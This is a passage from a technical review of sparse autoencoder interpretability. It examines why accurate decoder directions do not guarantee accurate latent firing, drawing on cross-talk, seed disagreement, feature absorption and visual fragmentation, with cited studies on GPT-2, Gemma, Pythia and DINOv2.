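Whether a latent fires depends on its encoder weights, which cosine matching leaves out. Costa and Tolooshams give an equation for how those weights determine a latent's value. For an active latent i with encoder weights wᵢ,

ẑᵢ = Σ (wᵢ·dⱼ)ẑⱼ + wᵢ·r + cᵢ, summed over all active latents j.

Here r is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and cᵢ is the encoder bias. The terms with j ≠ i are cross-talk. The cross-talk from feature j to latent i can differ from the cross-talk from feature i to latent j, whereas the overlap between two decoder directions is the same in either order. For example, if the directions are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder weights are (1, −0.75) for latent 1 and (0.6, 0.8) for latent 2, then feature 2 adds nothing to latent 1, but each unit of feature 1 adds 0.6 to latent 2.

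An encoder can compensate for cross-talk in several ways, which have different effects when a feature appears alone, as in Bal's tests. Suppose a latent's feature usually has a strength of 1 and its neighbours usually add 0.3. A tied encoder can subtract 0.3 with its bias or divide the whole response by 1.3. A separate encoder can instead point at right angles to the neighbours' directions.

| Compensation | Feature at 1, usual neighbours | Feature at 1, alone | Feature at 0.2, alone |
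|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Shorter encoder weights | 1 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Separate encoder direction | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The bias can keep a latent from firing on a weak feature even when the latent's direction is exactly right. Shorter weights alone never silence a latent, but they lower its score in top-k selection. In the tied SAEs of Costa and Tolooshams, the learned weight lengths and biases both closely followed the values that would cancel average cross-talk.

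Costa and Tolooshams also measured the overlap between latents that are active together, multiplying the cosine between two decoder directions by the product of their latents' values and averaging over inputs. In SAEs with a free encoder, the absolute values of these products summed to 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. Yet, as described earlier, a free encoder keeps cross-talk close to zero for the pairs most strongly active together. A large overlap between two learned directions is therefore weak evidence that their latents fire for each other's features.

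Their theory takes the set of active latents as given, so it explains the values of latents that fire but not why a particular latent does not fire.

### When accurate directions bring accurate firing

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that a feature's direction can be recovered without its pattern of activation, and vice versa. Both cases occur in the earlier example of two orthogonal features read with an exact solve. The tilted latent fires correctly, while the perfectly aligned one fires for an absent feature.

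According to the paper, the sparse reconstruction objective can itself favour the wrong solution, even with good optimisation and enough data. An encoder with a single ReLU adds another error, related to the amortisation gap, if the ideal rule for when a latent should fire is not close to a linear function with a threshold.

The paper names two conditions under which directions and activation patterns are recovered together. One is that single features dominate the inputs that shape a latent. To see why this helps, suppose a latent without biases fires only when feature 1 is present, and an orthogonal feature 2 of equal strength is also present on 10% of those inputs. The direction with the lowest error is then 6° from feature 1, but it is 32° away if feature 2 is present on half of them. With a tied encoder, the latent's response to feature 2 alone rises from 0.11 to 0.53, so the firing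 gets worse along with the direction.

The other condition is that the learned directions form a regular simplex, in which every pair is at the same angle and the directions sum to zero, such as three directions at 120° in a plane. A feature that appears alone has a negative inner product with the other directions, so only its own latent passes the ReLU. Two opposite directions are the simplest case, so opposite features cause no trouble if each has its own latent. When several features are present, their latents may not all fire. If two of the three features in the plane have strengths of 1 and 0.4, the inner products for their latents are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU removes the weaker feature.

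*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) shows that a layer of ReLUs finds the correct support with high probability if its weights are close to the true directions and those directions have low coherence. Opposite features have an absolute cosine of nearly 1, so they violate the coherence condition. But the two-latent solution for an isolated feature shows that low coherence is not necessary for finding the correct support.

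*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a lemma that matched directions give matched activations when reconstruction is accurate on most inputs. In the proof, a latent can read below a small threshold while its feature is active only if the feature's value lies in a short interval, whose length is proportional to the threshold. Under the lemma's assumptions, a latent therefore rarely misses its feature. All these results fit Shi and colleagues' general conclusion that a claim of recovery needs a model of the inputs and a procedure for reading the features, neither of which a cosine provides.

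### A first test on GPT-2

Bal's single-author audit uses a toy network with 22 features, and its rerun trains each SAE once. The firing and ablation tests present features one at a time, so they don't test interactions between features that are active together.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small. The true directions are unknown there, so Bal estimated a direction for each of 83 hand-written concepts by taking the difference between the average activations on eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not. Even with the threshold lowered to a cosine of 0.5, only seven concepts matched a latent. For one of the seven (14%), the matched latent never fired. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 58%.

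The matches look doubtful. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, at absolute cosines from 0.30 to 0.70 and with both signs. Three other latents were each the nearest match for four or five concepts. Bal suggests that the SAE may have too few separate directions for these concepts, but leaves open whether the estimated directions are to blame. They may well be, because an average of eight prompts is noisy, and the noise is largest along the directions in which activations vary most. If a few directions account for most of that variation, the estimates for unrelated concepts could all align partly with the same latent, with either sign. The estimated directions affect the firing test only by determining which latent is tested.

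## Language and vision models, where the true directions are unknown

The true directions in trained language and vision models are unknown, and estimates from prompts are noisy, as in the GPT-2 audit. Researchers have therefore compared learned directions with each other and looked for latents that don't activate on inputs where they should. Some of these comparisons put a lower bound on the angular error, but most of the results have several possible explanations.

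### Disagreement between SAEs trained on the same model

If SAEs found the true directions, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose matched them between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder weights and the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

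The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one were not shared with any of the other eight. Agreement fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

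The rate also depends on the criterion. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

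Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. In the table, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agreed, regardless of cosine similarity.

| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
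|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.454 (an angle of 63°). Yet this SAE preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did.

Two details complicate the comparison. The paper states that each run used its activations only once and that all runs had the same number of training steps. Both can't be true, because the runs had different amounts of data and the batch size was fixed at 2,048. If each activation was used once, the smallest run took about 2,400 steps and the reference about 244,000, so short training could explain the differences as well as scarce data could. Also, two of the three matched pairs printed as examples have the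 same index number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement on partners may come from those shared weights.

### From disagreement to a minimum angular error

Angles between directions obey the triangle inequality. If d and d′ are matched latents from two SAEs and f is any true direction, the angle between d and d′ is at most the sum of their angles to f. At least one of the latents is therefore off by at least half the angle between them. A pair at the 0.7 cosine threshold is 45.6° apart, so at least one latent is off by 22.8° or more. For a pair with the average cosine in the smallest BatchTopK run, this minimum is 31.5°.

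The inequality does not show which latent is wrong, and one of them could be exactly right. It also provides little information when the two latents represent different features. In one pair listed by Paulo and Belrose, one latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner fired on short fragments inside longer words. Their average cosine was 0.10. The second SAE most likely had no latent for the citations, so the low cosine would reflect a missing feature rather than a tilted direction.

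An unshared latent does not necessarily have a large error. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same true direction can have a cosine as low as 0.62 with each other. A latent can also fail Paulo and Belrose's criterion because its encoder weights differ from those of its counterpart, even if their decoder directions are identical.

When two latents do represent the same feature, their errors are probably larger than the minimum. Suppose both are off by θ, so that d = cos θ · f + sin θ · u and d′ = cos θ · f + sin θ · u′, where u and u′ are the directions of the two errors. Then

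d·d′ = cos²θ + sin²θ · (u·u′).

If the errors point in unrelated directions, u·u′ is close to zero, and a cosine of 0.7 between the latents means each is about 33° from the true direction. If the errors point the same way, u·u′ is 1, and the cosine between the latents is 1 however large θ is.

Agreement between seeds does not prove that a direction is correct, because two runs can easily repeat the same error. The most damaging tilts come from correlated features and a low L0, and they depend on the data and the settings, which are the same for every seed.

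Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the data grows. One assumption is that every solution with the lowest possible loss has the same features. Even if that is true, those features could still have the wrong directions.

### How closely similar directions fire together

When two latents have similar decoder directions, the angle between them strongly predicts how similar their activations are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. For each pair of latents, they plotted the cosine between the decoder directions against the similarity of the activations over many inputs. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation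 similarity (R² = 0.87).

In this range, latents that point in more similar directions tend to fire more similarly. But this compares learned latents with each other, not with a true feature. If two latents are both tilted towards the same neighbouring feature, they can fire falsely on the same inputs and still look very similar. The figure also covers SAEs of the same type, whose encoders probably relate to their decoders in similar ways, so the link may be weaker between SAEs where that relationship differs.

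A cosine below 0.5 often means that the smaller SAE has no version of the latent. The larger SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller one had cosines of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, and the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern, on average, across 657 latents with no close match. Adding latents with a cosine below 0.7 to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, while adding closer ones usually made it worse because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

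There is no fixed cosine threshold for deciding whether two latents are versions of the same feature. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, choosing each threshold after looking at the data. A cosine of 0.5 between latents from different SAEs might therefore mean a badly tilted version of the same feature in Gemma-2-2B but a separate feature in GPT-2.

### Feature absorption

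In feature absorption, the latent for a general feature stops firing when a more specific feature is present, because the specific feature's latent also represents part of the general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* with four orthogonal features of strength 1 and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs, and feature 1 on 5%, always with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 learned the right direction but did not fire when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 learned the sum of the two directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly.

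The learned direction of the specific latent is (f₀ + f₁)/√2, which is 45° from each true direction. Using this latent alone when both features are present lowers the L1 penalty, as with Till's composed features.

One encoder that produces these codes has the weights f₀ − f₁ for the general latent and √2·f₁ for the specific one. If f₀ and f₁ have strengths a and b, the general latent's activation is a − b, or zero if b is greater than a.

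| Feature 0 (general) | Feature 1 (specific) | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row. As in the earlier two-feature case, one direction is tilted 45° towards its neighbour, and the neighbour's latent loses recall. In the toy model, the general latent has a cosine of 1 with its feature but a recall of 80%, while the specific latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its feature and fires on exactly the right inputs. The two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71 with each other, yet the latents never fire together when the features have equal strength. So when one feature implies the other, two latents can have a high cosine and still fire on different inputs.

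In absorption, the sparsity penalty tilts the learned directions even though the SAE has a latent for every feature. Feature hedging, by contrast, tilts them when an SAE has too few latents.

For a language model, Chanin and colleagues used a word's first letter as the general feature because the correct answer is always known. In one SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 detected words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but did not fire on "short", which instead activated latent 1085, a latent that fires on variants of that word. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter.

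To find out why, they trained a linear probe to detect words starting with S from the activations. The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But on "short", latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. When they removed that component from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

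The missed firing is clear, since "short" starts with S and the model can spell it. The angular error is plausible but not proved. If the true direction for "short" were orthogonal to the probe's, a cosine of 0.12 would mean a tilt of only 7°, far less than the 45° in the toy model. This small tilt is enough here because the latent is so active. But the network may store "short" along a direction that overlaps with those of other S words. Then latent 1085's direction could be exactly right, and the first letter might not have a separate feature on that word.

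The same uncertainty applies to latents that seem to combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It represented each direction as a sum of about four others. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, included components for scientists, famous people and Germany. If the Einstein latent were an equal sum of four orthogonal true features, it would be 60° from each. But Einstein could also be a separate true feature whose direction overlaps with those of the components. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

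Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. These values are well below the 200 to 250 that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for layer 12 of the same model, so the best L0 may depend on which concepts a test uses. More training data does not seem to help either, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than their 500-million reference.

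### Latents lost when an adjective is added

Absorption concerns concepts that imply each other, but latents also become inactive when a phrase gains an unrelated detail. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" is added. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …", adding up to five adjectives before each noun. They counted how many of the latents active on the noun alone were inactive on the same noun after the adjectives were added.

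The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its latents. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and losses were higher in later layers. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

A tilted direction could produce such losses. If the latent for "yellow" leaned towards a shovel feature, an encoder that behaves like the exact solve would lower the reading on the shovel latent, possibly to zero. Bolik and colleagues examined the values before the ReLU or threshold to see how latents became inactive. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer had values near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. A small amount of leakage could have pushed them below their thresholds. But an absent feature would also give a value near zero, and in Mistral-7B nearly all such values were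 clearly negative.

To test interference between latents, Bolik and colleagues added combinations of up to 2,000 random decoder directions to the noun's activation. They scaled each combination to the same length as the activation. Combinations with positive weights caused losses of a similar size in some layers of the Gemma models, mainly the early and middle ones. With real adjectives, however, losses increased towards the later layers. They concluded that interference may contribute to the losses but is not enough to explain them.

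Their test uses random combinations, so it does not rule out tilts towards particular features. For example, a latent for "yellow" could lean systematically towards features of the nouns that the word often precedes. The added vector is also as long as the original activation, which may be a much larger change than an adjective causes.

Absorption is another possible cause, since "yellow shovel" could have its own latent. Bolik and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. The network may also have changed its representation of the noun. For instance, a feature for "the word after 'a'" should disappear from the noun when an adjective separates it from "a". About 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the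 noun itself, so the network may have already used the information and stopped representing it. Angular error is one of several possible explanations, and the experiment provides no direct evidence for it.

### Visual concepts split across latents

In image models, missed firings are visible as gaps in the region where a latent should fire. The vision model DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and produces an activation vector for each. A latent for grass should fire on every patch of a lawn. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, standard SAEs often leave gaps in regions like this, and different latents fire on neighbouring patches of the same object.

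A feature that lies between two learned directions could produce this pattern. As in the earlier example of one feature shared by two latents, a small difference between patches can move the whole activation from one latent to the other. The lawn would then look like a patchwork of two concepts, even though the feature was equally strong everywhere.

The paper gives two reasons for the fragmentation. First, at a fixed sparsity, latents that mix concepts can reconstruct better than latents that each represent one, as in the toy models with a low L0. Second, the SAE's loss treats each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not favor one latent that covers the whole lawn over several that cover scattered pieces.

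The researchers' alternative, Spatial-SAE, estimates part of each patch's code from the neighbouring patches and uses other latents for local details. Its loss encourages neighbours to have similar values in the shared part. The researchers compared it with a standard SAE on synthetic images with known directions, using 300 matched runs for each of four designs. Spatial-SAE had the better direction score in every run for TopK and BatchTopK, 99% of runs for JumpReLU and 86% for ReLU. Its F1 score for firing was also better in at least 85% of runs for each design. However, its reconstruction was worse in every run for TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU.

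For DINOv2, the score for each labelled class, such as grass, is the F1 of the best latent divided by that of a linear probe. Spatial-SAE raised this score from 57.5% to 65.4% with TopK. The improvement may not come from better directions, because the encoder of Spatial-SAE can use information from neighbouring patches and so could fill holes in a region even with the same decoder. The synthetic tests make angular error a plausible cause of fragmentation, but the DINOv2 results cannot separate its effect from that of encoder errors.

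### Reading neighbouring latents as a group

If a feature is split among several latents, adding their activations can recover what each one misses. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE in which one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". A classifier that used both latents detected the letter much better than one that used only the best. This test, called k-sparse probing, adds latents to the classifier one at a time and measures how much its F1 score improves.

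Evidence from different seeds also supports reading latents in groups. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappeared in at most 5% of other runs still collectively spanned much the same subspace from run to run. In a synthetic model whose true features occupied only a few dimensions, SAEs likewise found the right subspace without finding the individual features. For GPT-2, however, the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so a reader cannot use it to determine which five or ten latents to combine.

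Adding the latents' activations without weighting them can overstate the general feature. In the absorption example with both features at 1, the activations are 0 and 1.41, so their sum is 1.41 instead of 1. Multiplying each activation by the cosine between its latent's decoder direction and f₀ before adding gives the correct value, 0 × 1 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. This requires an estimate of f₀, and in this example the general latent's decoder direction is a good enough estimate.

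A group chosen by decoder cosine can still leave out the important latent. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only about 0.12 with the probe, so any higher threshold would exclude it, and other S words may have their own absorbing latents. Including every latent would avoid these omissions, but the weighted sum would then equal the inner product of the whole reconstruction with f₀, which includes cross-talk from all the coherent features that the sparse code was supposed to separate.

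### Testing a latent on inputs that contain the concept

Most interpretations of a latent start from the inputs on which it fires most strongly, which can reveal false firings but not missed ones. Chanin and colleagues instead checked latent 6510 on each word in a list, which is how they found that it does not fire on "short". Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a description as weak evidence if it is based only on selected activating examples, and as stronger evidence if it also predicts activation on new examples, including inputs that resemble the concept but do not contain it.

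Finding a latent's misses can take many examples. A latent that misses 5% of its feature's occurrences has about a 60% chance of firing on all of ten random examples, and it takes about 60 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing a miss. The examples also need to vary, because misses can cluster on particular words. For a "starts with S" feature, sixty sentences containing "sun" would not reveal misses on "short". Some latents may miss their feature only when a strong neighbour is present, so some examples should combine the feature with others that often accompany it.

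When a latent misses a concept, the cause could be the encoder, the threshold, a tilt in another latent's direction or the network itself. If a linear probe on the original activations detects the concept where the latent is inactive, the information is present in the activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent. But a probe can also use information that the network does not use, so its success does not prove that the concept has a single true direction.

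### Comparing latents across seeds

Training a second SAE with a new seed can reveal latents that depend on the starting weights. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, most latents reappeared in nearly all runs or almost none, so even one extra run would separate many of the stable latents from the unstable ones. Removing a random set of stable latents also increased reconstruction error much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fire about 40% as often as stable ones, so the larger set should still have accounted for more activations in total. After brief further training, new SAEs built from the most stable latents of several runs explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs.

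An unstable latent can still have an accurate interpretation. Paulo and Belrose found some latents that appeared in only one of nine SAEs but had descriptions that predicted their firing well. Such a latent may represent a real feature that the other runs missed.

Consistency between runs is also weak evidence against the errors that matter most. In the GPT-2 experiment from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, adding a penalty made partly aligned latents more common and more consistent between runs. Absorption may be just as consistent. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training and fewer active latents tend to increase absorption, yet both changes increased agreement between their SAEs. An SAE trained with another seed at the same low L0 could learn the same mixture again, so a reader could also vary the L0 or the number of latents.
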